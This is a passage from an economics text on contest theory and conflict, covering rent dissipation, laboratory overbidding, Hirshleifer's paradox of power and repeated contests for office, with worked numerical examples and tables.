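Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, examine Tullock's explanations for the small amount of lobbying he saw. One is that voters in a democracy would object to open gifts, so politicians have to disguise them. A government that wants to favour bus drivers might create jobs for them by subsidising near-empty routes instead of raising their pay. If the routes cost taxpayers 100 and only 20 of it reaches the drivers, the drivers have 20 to compete for. Lobbying is then small compared with the cost of the policy, but the other 80 is spent on running near-empty buses.

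Tullock's other explanation was that interest groups are hard to organise, because members benefit from successful lobbying whether or not they contributed to it. Hillman and Ursprung accept both explanations but think they apply less well to autocracies. They also note that governments have little reason to publish data on the favours they grant. Researchers have had to rely on indirect signs of lobbying, such as the number of lawyers, expensive restaurants and golf courses in a capital city, so some of the missing spending may have gone unobserved.

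Risk aversion may also explain why contestants spend less than the prize is worth. Effort makes losing less likely, but it also leaves a loser worse off, because it can't recover the resources it spent. Most models predict that risk-averse parties spend less than risk-neutral ones, although economists have constructed exceptions. This reasoning depends on the loser still having a use for the resources it saved. If it would not, fear of losing could make it spend more.

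Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, propose an explanation that works even when the parties simply divide the prize and face no risk. They assume that each extra unit of the prize matters less to a party than the one before, and that the party judges what it wins separately from what it spends. If v(z) is the value a party puts on a share z, and each unit of effort costs 1, dissipation at m = 1 is

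D = ((n − 1)/n) × v′(V/n)

where v′ is the value of one more unit of the prize. When v′ is always 1, this is the earlier formula. When v′ falls as the share grows, dissipation is high for small prizes and low for large ones.

Suppose there are two parties and v(z) is the square root of z, with all amounts in millions of dollars. For a $2 million prize, they spend a total of $500,000, or 25 percent of the prize. For a $200 million prize, they spend $5 million, or 2.5 percent, and for a $20,000 prize, they spend $50,000, or 250 percent.

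Dickson and colleagues suggest that this could explain both why lobbying for large privileges looks cheap and why people overspend on small prizes in laboratories. The explanation is more convincing for lobbying, since a company's lobbyists may well care less about the last million than the first. But someone who pays 25,000 dollars for half of a 20,000-dollar prize must want it for something other than the money. Dickson and colleagues mention status, and contests in which the prize arrives long after the effort. In a laboratory, however, subjects spend and win cash within a single session.

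### What people spend in laboratories

Experimenters can set the prize, the number of contestants and the contest success function, and observe effort directly. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of contests between identical parties at m = 1. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium prediction. The median excess was 72 percent, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 percent.

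If two parties competing for a prize of 100 spent 72 percent more than predicted, they would spend 43 each, or 86 percent of the prize in total. Four parties with the same excess would spend about 129 in total, so they would lose money on average, as subjects did in several of the studies. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) presents as typical a distribution of efforts in which almost 80 percent of participants spent more than predicted.

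One explanation is that subjects make mistakes. If confused subjects pick amounts at random, their average spending depends on how much money the experimenter gives them. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium effort is 22.5. Subjects who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. The closeness of these figures suggests that mistakes matter, although subjects with more money may also have spent more because they felt richer.

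Mistakes could also explain why the excess grows with the number of contestants. In one experiment it was 30 percent with two contestants, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. Equilibrium effort falls as contestants join, but a confused subject's average effort does not. The evidence on how the excess changes with the money subjects receive is less settled. Chowdhury and Moffatt note in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* that the mistakes theory predicts an excess that grows more and more slowly as subjects receive more, while another experiment found that it rose and then fell.

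Subjects may also enjoy winning. When Sheremeta asked subjects to compete for a prize of zero, more than 40 percent of them still spent money, and those who spent more had also tended to spend more when the prize was real. But some may have felt that the experimenter expected them to bid, and others may have been confused in both contests. The pleasure of winning would also have to be very large to explain the whole excess. If winning is worth w on top of the prize V, the equilibrium effort is (n − 1)(V + w)/n², so an excess of 72 percent requires w to be 72 percent of V.

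Subjects may also care about doing better than their rivals. This gives them an extra reason to spend, because their spending lowers their rivals' expected gains. In one study, 67 percent of subjects behaved this way.

Other explanations fit less well. People tend to overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones, which could raise spending when there are many contestants. With two contestants, however, this bias predicts an effort of 0.13V, about half the standard prediction of 0.25V, while subjects usually spend more than 0.25V. Sheremeta reports that risk-averse and loss-averse subjects spend less than others, so these traits help explain why subjects differ but not why most overspend.

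Subjects also have little chance to learn from their mistakes. In a two-party contest for 100, a party that spends 37.5 against a rival's 25 expects to gain 22.5, compared with 25 if it had also spent 25. Overspending by half reduces its expected gain by only a tenth, which is hard to notice when each round ends in a win or a loss. When experimenters divided the prize in proportion to effort instead of awarding it all to one winner, subjects spent amounts closer to the equilibrium. This is direct evidence that real people do not behave the same way under both rules, as risk-neutral parties would.

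Some of the excess comes from the design of the experiments. Subjects spend less when they earned their money beforehand. When two rivals can talk to each other, they usually agree to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, subjects often settled a contest by tossing a coin, even when one side was stronger or the result was not binding. But the excess is even larger when groups compete with each other, so it is harder to dismiss the excess in conflicts between states or companies.

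The theory is better at predicting which of two contests will waste more than at predicting how much either will waste. Sheremeta's 2018 survey finds that total effort rises with the size of the prize and, in most studies, with the number of contestants. It falls when luck matters more and, as the formula for λ predicts, when contestants are unevenly matched.

### When spending is not waste

Rent dissipation overstates the social loss when some of the spending is only a transfer to other people. Hillman and Ursprung point out that Gary Becker, who modelled interest groups competing over taxes and subsidies, left their spending on political pressure out of the social cost. This might be reasonable for cash paid to someone else, but it is harder to justify for the working hours of lobbyists, who could have been producing something.

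Fighting can also destroy part of the prize, so the total loss exceeds the spending. If a war over an oil field worth 100 would ruin a fifth of it, the two states are competing for 80. At m = 1 they spend 20 each, down from 25, but the total loss rises from 50 to 60 because the war also destroys 20.

In other contests, the effort produces something useful. Employees who compete for a promotion add to their firm's output, and firms that race for a patent produce research. Sheremeta notes that a government might want more spending in a research race, because others benefit from the results. If every unit of effort in a two-party contest for a prize of 100 produced 0.6 units of benefit for outsiders, the contestants would still spend 50, but the net loss to society would be only 20. The benefit may be much smaller when two firms make the same discovery separately, because outsiders need the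 discovery only once.

The saving also depends on who receives the benefit. Suppose each contestant recovers half of what it spends, for example as equipment it can later sell. Effort is then half as expensive, so at m = 1 each party spends 50 instead of 25. Together they spend 100 and recover 50, so their net loss is 50, the same as if the effort had produced nothing useful.

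## Why the weaker side devotes more of its resources to fighting

Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that when a rich state and a poor state fight over everything they both produce, the gap between them often narrows rather than widens, because the poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. He added that the richer side gains ground if the contest is decisive enough.

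In Hirshleifer's model, the two sides fight over a prize produced from their own resources, so their wealth determines its size, and the richer side contributes most of it.

### Hirshleifer's model

Hirshleifer was thinking more of a lasting rivalry than of a single war. In a passage quoted in Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, he describes the parties as choosing a steady position between struggle and accommodation. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice.

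Each side first splits its endowment between productive effort and fighting effort, so R1 = E1 + F1 and R2 = E2 + F2. The two productive efforts then combine to give total income:

I = A(E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

The number A measures how productive work is, and it rises with technical progress. The number s measures how complementary the two sides' work is, meaning how much each side's work raises the value of the other's. At s = 1 and A = 1, total income is E1 + E2, as when two states grow the same grain on separate land. If s rises to 2, two sides that each put in 25 produce 100 together, while one side that puts in 50 alone produces 50. Two countries that trade heavily with each other would have a higher s than two that do not.

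The ratio form then gives each side its share, p1 or p2, so the sides' incomes are p1 × I and p2 × I. Heley (2022) points out in *The Paradox of Power*, a restatement of the model with computer code, that this puts all income into a common pool that either side can capture. In this model, neither side has a stronger claim to what it produces than its rival does.

### Equal arms from unequal endowments

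The simplest case has s = 1 and A = 1. Suppose the first side moves one more unit from farming to arms. Its share rises by about m × p1 × p2/F1, and it gains that fraction of the total income I. But total income falls by one unit, and the first side would have received p1 of that unit. It has no reason to change its arms when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

F1 = m × p2 × I

For the second side, the same reasoning gives F2 = m × p1 × I. If the first side had more arms, it would also have the larger share, but the two equations would then give it fewer arms than its rival. The same contradiction arises if the second side has more. The two sides must therefore have equal arms and equal shares, whatever their endowments. Putting F = mI/2 into I = R1 + R2 − 2F gives

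F = m(R1 + R2) / (2(1 + m))

When m = 1, each side puts a quarter of the combined endowments into arms, so half of all resources go into fighting. If the endowments are 60 and 40, each side acquires 25 units of arms, which takes 42 percent of the richer side's endowment and 62.5 percent of the poorer side's. The richer side uses the rest of its endowment to grow 35 units of grain and the poorer side grows 15, and they divide the total of 50 equally. Two states with endowments of 50 each would have the same arms and incomes.

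If both sides start by putting half of their endowments into arms, the richer side has 30 units of arms and the poorer side 20, and they get 30 and 20 units of grain, in proportion to what they started with. One more unit of arms would win the poorer side about 0.6 units of grain from its rival and lose it only 0.4, its share of the one unit of grain that would no longer be grown. For the richer side, an extra unit of arms would win about 0.4 and lose 0.6. The poorer side therefore arms more and the richer side arms less, until both have about 25 units of arms.

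Caruso makes the same point by letting the poorer side's endowment shrink towards zero. The return on its farming also falls towards zero, because it has too few arms to keep a share of any harvest, but the return on its arms does not, because it can still take the richer side's grain.

General technical progress does not change any of this. Doubling A doubles both the harvest that a unit of arms can win and the harvest lost by making that unit, so both sides arm as before and their incomes double.

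More decisive contests lead to more arms. With endowments that add up to 100, each side devotes 16.7 units to arms at m = 0.5 and 33.3 at m = 2, if both endowments are large enough. Total arms never exceed the combined endowments, although they can in the formula for an external prize. As m rises, total arms approach the combined endowments and the harvest approaches zero.

### The strong form and the weak form

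Hirshleifer called the result with equal incomes the strong form of the paradox. In the weak form, incomes are unequal but less so than endowments. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe the two forms this way, as does Caruso.

The strong form can hold only if the poorer side has enough resources to supply half of the total arms. At m = 1, it must own at least a quarter of all resources, so the richer side can have at most three times as much. In general, the limiting ratio is (2 + m)/m, which is 5 to 1 at m = 0.5 and 2 to 1 at m = 2. Beyond this limit, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and would commit more if it could, which is a corner solution.

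Suppose m, s and A all equal 1 and the endowments are 8 and 1. The poorer side puts its single unit into arms. The richer side's best reply is 2 units of arms, leaving 6 for farming. It gets two thirds of the harvest, so the incomes are 4 and 2. The richer side starts with eight times the poorer side's resources and ends with twice its income. The table gives this and other worked examples with the same values of m, s and A.

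| Endowments | Arms | Part of endowment spent on arms | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 50% and 50% | 25 and 25 |
| 60 and 40 | 25 and 25 | 42% and 62.5% | 25 and 25 |
| 75 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 33% and 100% | 25 and 25 |
| 8 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 25% and 100% | 4 and 2 |
| 99 and 1 | 9 and 1 | 9% and 100% | 81 and 9 |

In these examples, the poorer side never has more arms than the richer side. It fights harder only relative to what it owns. If the contest is a single battle for the whole harvest, its chance of winning is one in two in the first three rows, one in three in the fourth and one in ten in the last.

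The poorer side can also lose from the conflict in absolute terms. If property were secure, the side with 40 would grow 40 and keep it. Without secure property, it loses 15 and the richer side loses 35. At m = 1, the poorer side gains from the absence of property rights only beyond the 3 to 1 limit, where it is too poor to farm at all. In the fourth row, for example, it starts with 1 and ends with 2.

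Equal incomes also leave little reason to become richer. If the side with 40 raised its endowment to 50, the total endowment would be 110 and each side would get an income of 27.5. Of the 10 extra units, the two sides would put 5 into arms, the rival would get 2.5, and the side that earned them would keep 2.5.

Hirshleifer's historical examples, which Caruso quotes, include the Vietnam War and the poor nomadic tribes that preyed on rich cities and empires. The nomads fit the model well, since they took what the cities produced and had little production of their own to give up. Vietnam fits less well because North Vietnam was not fighting for a share of American output. Control of South Vietnam was closer to an external prize, and it mattered far more to one side than to the other. That difference in stakes alone could explain why the war went as it did, without the paradox of power.

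Hirshleifer also used the paradox to explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor. Taxes do fall on what people produce, so the prize comes from the contestants' own production. But where everyone has one vote, poorer citizens can outvote richer ones without devoting a larger share of their resources to politics. Redistribution would support his explanation better if there were evidence that poorer citizens do devote a larger share.

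### What equal incomes depend on

The common pool is the most doubtful assumption in the model. Suppose that each side can hide half of its harvest where no army can reach it, leaving the other half contested. With endowments of 60 and 40 and m = 1, the two sides still arm equally, but each puts only 12.5 units into arms. The richer side grows 47.5 units of grain and the poorer side 27.5. Each gets half of the contested grain and keeps what it has hidden, so their incomes are 42.5 and 32.5. Both are better off than if the whole harvest were contested, and only the weak form of the paradox holds. The strong form therefore requires production that is easy to seize as well as a lack of courts.

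Complementarity has a similar effect on incomes. At s = 2, with the same endowments and all income contested, the richer side puts 26.5 units into arms and the poorer side 22.5, and their incomes are 53.7 and 45.6. The poorer side still puts a larger share of its endowment into arms, 56 percent against 44, but no longer matches its rival's total. Its productive work is now scarce relative to the richer side's, so each unit it moves out of production reduces output by more than a unit moved by the richer side.

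For the same reason, the poorer side always produces something when s is above 1. With endowments of 8 and 1 and s = 2, it puts about 83 percent of its endowment into arms and the rest into production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report a general result of this kind by Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos, that the side with the larger endowment is more likely to win if the two sides' work is complementary. They say that risk aversion also makes endowments matter again. The exact equality of incomes therefore holds only for risk-neutral parties whose outputs simply add up.

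Equality is harder to sustain with more than two parties. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) compares contests over joint production with contests over a fixed prize. As more parties join, each spends less on fighting over a fixed prize but more on fighting over joint production, because newcomers add output to fight over as well as arms. In the joint production contest at m = 1, if every party has 50 units of resources, each puts 25 into arms when there are two parties and 45 when there are ten.

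If the ten have different endowments, each must be able to put 90 percent of the average endowment into arms for their incomes to be equal. A party with even slightly less than that is at a corner solution, where it puts its whole endowment into arms and still falls short. With two parties, the poorer one needs only half the average endowment. The strong form is therefore mainly a result about pairs of rivals, unless the contest is much less decisive.

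### Why the less productive side has more power

So far, the weaker side has been the one with the smaller endowment, but the two sides may also differ in how efficiently they turn resources into goods. Hausken notes that a party that produces goods inefficiently may put a larger fraction of its resources into fighting, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that this can give it the larger share.

Let b1 and b2 be the amounts of grain that the two sides grow from each unit of resources they put into farming. Both still make one unit of arms from one unit of resources. When neither side is at a corner, the ratio of their arms is

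F2/F1 = (b1/b2)^(1/(1 + m))

so the side that is worse at farming has more arms. The endowments do not appear in the formula.

Suppose that m = 1, both sides have 50 units of resources, and the first grows 4 units of grain from each unit it farms while the second grows 1. The first side puts 20.8 units into arms and the second puts in 41.7. They harvest 125 units of grain in total, and the first side grows about 117 of them. The second side has twice as many arms, so it takes two thirds of the harvest, or 83.3. The first side gets the other 41.7, but it would have had 200 if property were secure.

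The second side devotes more of its resources to fighting because it gives up only one unit of grain for each unit of arms, while the first side gives up four. Both sides are following their comparative advantage by specialising in what they give up least to do. In ordinary trade this makes both better off, but here the second side, which is worse at farming, specialises in arms and uses them to take the first side's grain.

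But the argument does not hold if the better farmer is also better at making arms. Suppose the first side can make either four units of arms or four units of grain from each unit of resources. It then has in effect an endowment of 200 against 50, and the second side is at a corner, where it puts all its resources into arms. The first side gets 76 units of grain and the second 62. A modern economy that is good at making tractors is usually good at making tanks too, so high productivity need not weaken a state in this way. The result applies better where fighting takes physical strength, or time that people could otherwise spend on skilled work.

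Garfinkel and Skaperdas think the model helps to explain why, for much of history, the people with the highest living standards were those who fought or commanded fighters. Kings, lords and knights lived on what others produced. This pattern fits the model, but it also fits the opposite order of events, so it cannot by itself show which explanation is right. A knight who has trained for war since childhood will be bad at farming because he chose fighting, and a lord's wealth in land may have paid for his soldiers.

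Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) still count an inverse relationship between compensation and productivity among the predictions that set models of conflict apart from traditional economics. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite work suggesting a similar pattern in firms and other organisations, where employees who are good at influencing their superiors may do better than those who are good at their jobs, unless rules limit such influence.

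### When only one side arms

Under the ratio form, both sides always arm. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, Skaperdas (1992) allowed for rules under which an unarmed side keeps part of the output, and showed that conflict can then be avoided, even between parties that meet only once and have no courts.

In the set-up Caruso describes, each party has one unit of a resource that it can turn into arms or into a productive input. The production technology has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles the output. A party's chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest when the two sides have equal arms, as in the difference form. The parties can fight for the whole output or divide it according to their chances of winning. Skaperdas measures a party's power by its chance of winning.

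A worked example with the difference form shows the three outcomes that Skaperdas found. Each side has 50 units of resources, and their harvests are added together. The table gives results for different values of k, the decisiveness of the contest, and of the first side's skill at farming.

| k | Grain per unit of resources | Arms | Harvest | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
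| 0.02 | 3 and 1 | 0 and 39.6 | 160.4 | 50 and 110.4 |
| 0.04 | 1 and 1 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| 0.04 | 3 and 1 | 18.1 and 45.6 | 100 | 25 and 75 |

In the first row, neither side arms. The first unit of arms would raise a side's share of the harvest by about half a percentage point, worth half a unit of grain, but the side would also lose half a unit, its share of the grain it would no longer grow. Skaperdas called this outcome full cooperation. It occurs only when arms have little effect on the result and the two sides give up similar amounts of output to make them. If either side gave up much less, it would arm.

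In the second row, the first side is three times as good at farming as in the first row, and nothing else is different. The harvest is now a larger prize, but the second side still forgoes the same amount of grain for each unit of arms. It acquires 39.6 units and takes 69 percent of the harvest. The first side still acquires none, because it would lose 0.94 units of grain by acquiring its first unit of arms and gain only 0.69.

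This is what Skaperdas meant when he wrote that cooperation is consistent with domination. Only one side is armed, nobody resists, and the harvest is larger than in any other row. Yet the side that grows 150 of the 160 units of grain gets less than a third of them. Calling this even partial cooperation stretches the word, since that side gives way only because resisting would leave it worse off.

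Caruso explains that one side arms alone only when arms have a fairly small effect, though it can be larger than under full cooperation, and the two sides differ enough in productivity. The side that arms is always the one that gives up less output by arming. When arms have a large effect and productivity is similar, both sides arm, as in the third row. In the fourth row, the first side is productive enough at farming to arm less than its rival, but not enough to go unarmed.

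Skaperdas summarised the pattern by saying that, other things being equal, a party has less power the more its resources can produce. In the second row, the first side's 50 units are worth 150 in grain and the second side's only 50. Two landowners deciding whether to hire soldiers or farmhands would make the same comparison, and the one with the poorer soil would hire more soldiers.

The first side's income is 50 in both the first and second rows, although it has tripled its yield. When only the second side is armed, it keeps buying arms as long as one more unit wins it more grain than it costs. In this example, it stops when the first side's income has fallen to 1/k, which is 50 units at k = 0.02. If the first side improved its yield again, the second side would buy still more arms, and the first side would gain nothing from the better harvest until the second side had spent its whole endowment.

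## When the stronger side pulls ahead, and what experiments show

The guns-and-grain model has an exact threshold for m, well above the m = 1 used in most worked examples. Above that threshold, the richer side can increase its advantage, which is the exception Hirshleifer allowed to the paradox of power.

### How decisive the contest must be

A higher m makes both sides buy more arms, so a smaller gap in endowments is enough to make the poorer side spend everything it has on arms. At m = 4, this happens once the richer side's endowment is (2 + m)/m = 1.5 times the poorer side's. Beyond that ratio, the richer side has more arms, and a high m turns a small lead in arms into a much larger lead in grain.

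With m = 4 and endowments of 200 and 100, the poorer side puts all 100 into arms, and the richer side's best reply is 116.7. The ratio of arms is 1.167, which raised to the fourth power gives the richer side odds of 1.85 to 1. The harvest is only 83.3, of which the richer side gets 54.1 and the poorer side 29.2, so the ratio of incomes is still slightly lower than the 2 to 1 ratio of endowments. If the richer side starts with 300 instead, it buys 138.4 units of arms and the incomes are 127.0 and 34.6, a ratio of 3.67 to 1, which is higher than the 3 to 1 ratio of endowments.

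The table gives the ratio of the richer side's income to the poorer side's for other cases.

| Decisiveness | Endowments 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 31 |
| m = 2 | 1 | 1.66 | 4.52 | 157 |
| m = 3 | 1.38 | 2.57 | 8 | 402 |
| m = 4 | 1.85 | 3.67 | 12.1 | 757 |

The dividing line is m = 3, below which the richer side never comes out further ahead than it started. With endowments of 8 and 1, the richer side buys 2 units of arms and the poorer side buys 1, leaving a harvest of 6, whether m is 1 or 3. At m = 1, having twice the force gives the richer side odds of 2 to 1. At m = 3, it gives odds of 8 to 1, which exactly restores the original lead. Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that m is at most 1, so the richer side cannot increase its lead in their version of the model.

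Even at m = 4, the richer side's share of income exceeds its share of the endowments only when the endowment ratio is between about 2.2 to 1 and 235 to 1. At 1,000 to 1, it takes 99.87 percent of the harvest, and more arms would use up more grain than they would win. The poorer side therefore gets 0.13 percent of the income, slightly more than its 0.1 percent of the endowments.

If m is above 3, an army twice the size of its enemy wins more than eight times in nine. That is plausible for a single battle, and the battle records that Dupuy studied point towards high decisiveness if the ratio form is right at all. It is less plausible for a long rivalry over everything two countries produce, because a beaten army can regroup. The same two rivals could have a high m on the battlefield and a low m in the division of their incomes, and the paradox depends on the m for incomes.

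The stronger side also pulls ahead only relative to its rival. In the 200 and 100 case, both sides end with less than a third of what they would have had if neither had armed.

### Better arms and safer output

In Hirshleifer's model, a unit of resources has the same fighting power whichever side spends it. But a richer state may get more from each unit because it has better technology or better-trained troops. Suppose each unit of the richer state's arms counts as λ units of its rival's, with m = 1. Each side still does best by setting its arms equal to its rival's share multiplied by the harvest, so the side with the larger share has fewer arms. Substituting this into the odds, λF1/F2, gives an income ratio of √λ when neither side is at a corner.

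With endowments of 60 and 40, the richer side therefore gains ground only if λ is above 2.25, the square of its 1.5 to 1 lead. At λ = 4, the richer side puts 16.7 units into arms and the poorer side puts in 33.3, and their incomes are 33.3 and 16.7 respectively. The poorer side fights harder, putting 83 percent of its endowment into arms compared with its rival's 28 percent, but still falls further behind.

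Wealth may also change how much a party is willing to spend. *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) describes a model by Schroyen and Treich in which wealth has two opposing effects. A rich party misses each unit it spends less, but it also benefits less from the prize. Either effect can be larger, so theory alone cannot predict whether the rich will fight more.

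Protecting property brings incomes back towards endowments, as the hidden grain example showed. In the 60 and 40 case, the income ratio was 1.31 with half of each harvest safe. It rises to 1.47 with nine tenths safe and reaches 1.5, the ratio of the endowments, only when all the grain is safe. As long as both sides farm and fight, protection cannot raise the income ratio above the endowment ratio. The formula gives a higher ratio for high values of m, but at those values each side would do better to buy no arms and live on what it could keep.

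Protection works differently when the poorer side puts everything into arms. That side has no harvest to protect, so only the richer side benefits. At m = 3 with endowments of 8 and 1, letting each side keep a fifth of what it grows raises the ratio of the richer side's income to the poorer side's from 8 to about 8.5.

### When the richer side wants the prize more

In the guns-and-grain model, a side that cared twice as much about grain would arm just as much as before, because it would also care twice as much about the grain it gave up to arm. How much each side values the prize matters when the prize is something other than what they spend to get it.

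An oil field might be worth 150 to a state with refineries and 50 to a poorer neighbour without them. At m = 1 the two spend in proportion to these valuations, 28.1 and 9.4, and the richer state wins three times in four. If their endowments are 60 and 40, the richer state spends 47 percent of its endowment and the poorer one 23 percent, so both parts of the paradox fail. By the same reasoning, the poorer side has the advantage whenever it has more at stake, as when a small country fights for its survival and a large one for a border province. Wealth and valuation need not go together, so a model that leaves out valuation will overestimate the poorer side in some conflicts and underestimate it in others.

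A limit on spending can stop the party that values the prize more from pulling ahead, but Che and Gale showed, as Baik and colleagues note, that capping budgets may raise total spending. In the all-pay auction with valuations of 100 and 50, total spending averages 37.5 without a cap. If neither party may spend more than 24, both spend exactly 24 and the total rises to 48, because even the second party gains from paying 24 for an even chance at a prize worth 50 to it.

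### An advantage that carries over to the next round

All of these contests end after one round. In *Fighting Against the Odds*, Mehlum and Moene (2006) studied struggles in which the winner also gets an advantage in the next fight, as a government does when it controls the army and the police. They found that an unequal fight can then be fiercer than an equal one, contrary to the usual result that evenly matched parties spend the most. Their later paper, *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry* (2016), compares this to the children's game of king of the hill, where the child on top can push down and the other has to push up.

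In each round of the model, an incumbent and a challenger fight over an immediate rent D. The winner is the incumbent in the next round. Each unit that the incumbent spends counts as λ units of the challenger's spending, and both sides value a gain in the next round at a fraction δ of the same gain now. What they are really fighting for is

W = D + δ × (value of starting the next round as incumbent − value of starting it as challenger)

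At m = 1, an incumbent with an edge of λ wins with probability p = λ/(1 + λ), and each side spends p(1 − p)W. After this spending, the incumbent expects to gain p²W from the round and the challenger (1 − p)²W. The difference is (2p − 1)W, so

W = D/(1 − δ(2p − 1))

The table shows what this implies for a rent of 100 and δ = 0.8. The third column gives total spending if the same two parties fought only once.

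| Incumbent's edge (λ) | Incumbent's chance | Spending if fought once | Full stake (W) | Spending per round if repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 75% | 37.5 | 167 | 62.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 18 | 278 | 50 |
| 99 | 99% | 2 | 463 | 9.2 |

A larger edge discourages the challenger, who has less chance of winning, but it also makes office more valuable to both sides. Mehlum and Moene find that the increase in value outweighs the discouragement while the edge is moderate, but not once it is large. In their formula, the peak is at λ = √((1 + δ)/(1 − δ)), which is 3 in this example. If the parties care nothing about the future, δ is 0 and the peak is back at equal strength.

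The result holds only if the advantage comes from holding office. If one side has better troops whether or not it governs, winning this round does not improve its chances in the next. The stake then stays at D, and spending falls as the sides become less equal, as in a single contest. A rich state facing a poor one is closer to this case, unless victory brings something the loser could have used equally well, such as control of a strait.

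The symmetric version of the model also has no permanently stronger side. If the incumbent has an edge of 9, it wins nine more rounds on average before it loses, and its rival then gets the same edge. An observer who watched only a few rounds could easily mistake the incumbent's position for greater strength.

In the 2016 paper, some groups benefit from office more than others. Spending in a single round is highest when a strong incumbent faces a challenger who would never lose office after winning it. With the same rent and δ, the two can spend about 112 in one round, which is more than the rent. The challenger spends roughly 77 of that, despite having only a 30 percent chance of winning. Mehlum and Moene see apartheid South Africa this way, since both sides knew that the white regime would not return once it had fallen.

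They also show that a weak group can be worse off if it would gain an advantage by taking office, because the current incumbent fights harder to keep it out. Outsiders who try to end a civil war by promising to secure the winner's position may therefore intensify the fighting now, because the promise makes winning more valuable.

It is hard to say how far to trust any of this. Mehlum and Moene cite figures showing that since the Cold War more than 40 percent of ceasefires and other war endings were followed by renewed violence within five years, which supports modelling wars as repeated contests. But they use historical cases as illustrations, without measuring spending or the incumbent's edge. The South African conflict also ended in a negotiated transfer of power, which the model does not allow for.

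Decisiveness also affects whether a party that has fallen behind keeps fighting. Häfner's tug-of-war uses all-pay auctions for the individual battles. *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* uses the ratio form instead, and both players keep making an effort until the last battle. Because luck decides some battles, the player who is behind sometimes wins one, and the lead is likely to change hands.

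Laboratory subjects can also build up a lead. *Ruling the Roost* (2024) reports an experiment in which six players competed repeatedly for prizes. When the rules allowed patronage, the most successful player won almost half of the prizes on average and the least successful won 2 percent. Without patronage, they won 20 and 13 percent, and winning one prize made a player less likely to win later ones. Inequality under patronage was still less extreme than the theory predicted.

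### Testing the paradox directly

Hirshleifer helped test his own model in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects, who had to choose between producing and fighting. They asked whether subjects would reach the Nash equilibrium or cooperate by fighting less, and whether the poorer side would improve its relative position. Subjects kept the same partner throughout some sessions and were randomly given new partners each round in others.

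The subjects' behaviour was much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to full cooperation, but it drifted somewhat towards cooperation. The drift was stronger between fixed partners, and in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. Partners also tended to depart from the equilibrium together, so when one held back, the other did too. Durham and colleagues suggest that subjects were learning to cooperate. Baik and colleagues describe the experiment as finding support for the paradox of power.

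It is a little surprising that subjects held back at all, since people usually overspend in laboratory contests over an external prize. Whether this weakens the paradox depends on how they hold back. In the 60 and 40 example at m = 1, each side's equilibrium arms are 25. If both cut their arms to 20, the harvest rises to 60 and each gets 30, so incomes are still equal. If they make the same total cut but arm in proportion to their endowments, with 24 and 16, the incomes are 36 and 24, the same ratio as the endowments. Both are forms of cooperation, and people who think a fair division should reflect what each side brought might well prefer the second.

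An experiment like this can show whether people behave as the model predicts when its rules apply. The experimenters stipulate that all output can be seized and that neither side has better weapons, the assumptions most open to doubt outside the laboratory. Laboratory support for the paradox is therefore better evidence of how people respond to incentives than of whether poor countries catch up with rich ones by fighting them.

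### What a larger budget does

Sheremeta had compared two budgets, and Baik and colleagues tested a wider range. They put students into fixed groups of three, whose members competed for a prize of 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds, with m = 1. In each round, every student received a budget and kept whatever they did not bid. The equilibrium bid is 40 tokens for any budget large enough to cover it.

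| Treatment | Budget per round | Separate payment | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 0 | 46.4 |
| Medium | 180 | 0 | 69.5 |
| High | 540 | 0 | 45.9 |
| Wealth | 180 | 360, once | 46.6 |

Doubling the budget from 90 to 180 raised bids by half, but tripling it to 540 brought them back down. Random mistakes could explain the rise but not the fall, since a larger budget leaves more room for them. Baik and colleagues proposed that subjects with large budgets felt richer and so cared less about winning. To test this, they gave another set of subjects a budget of 180 and a single payment of 360 tokens that they could not bid. These subjects bid about as little as those with a budget of 540.

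The comparison is well designed. The experimenters paid subjects the average of five randomly chosen rounds, so the extra 360 tokens per round in the high treatment were worth £10.80 in total, the same as the single payment. The size of the effect is odd, though. An extra £10.80 is very little compared with a student's yearly income, so ordinary risk aversion should hardly change bids. Risk aversion explains the effect better if subjects treated the experiment's money as separate from their other finances. Baik and colleagues also measured attitudes to risk and found that these did not predict bids, but they suggest that a different measure might have.

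Chowdhury and Moffatt found a similar rise and fall when they compared results across 39 earlier experiments, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to one group of students. But it is more limited as evidence on the paradox of power. In Baik and colleagues' experiment, bids fell from 52 percent of the low budget to 8 percent of the high one, but equilibrium bids would also have fallen, from 44 to 7 percent. More importantly, everyone in a session had the same budget, so no poor subject faced a rich one, and nobody could use their tokens to produce anything. Baik and colleagues propose testing unequal budgets next. They also suggest that middle-income societies will see more conflict than poor or rich ones over a prize of the same value, which is a large extrapolation from this experiment.

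### Military budgets and droughts

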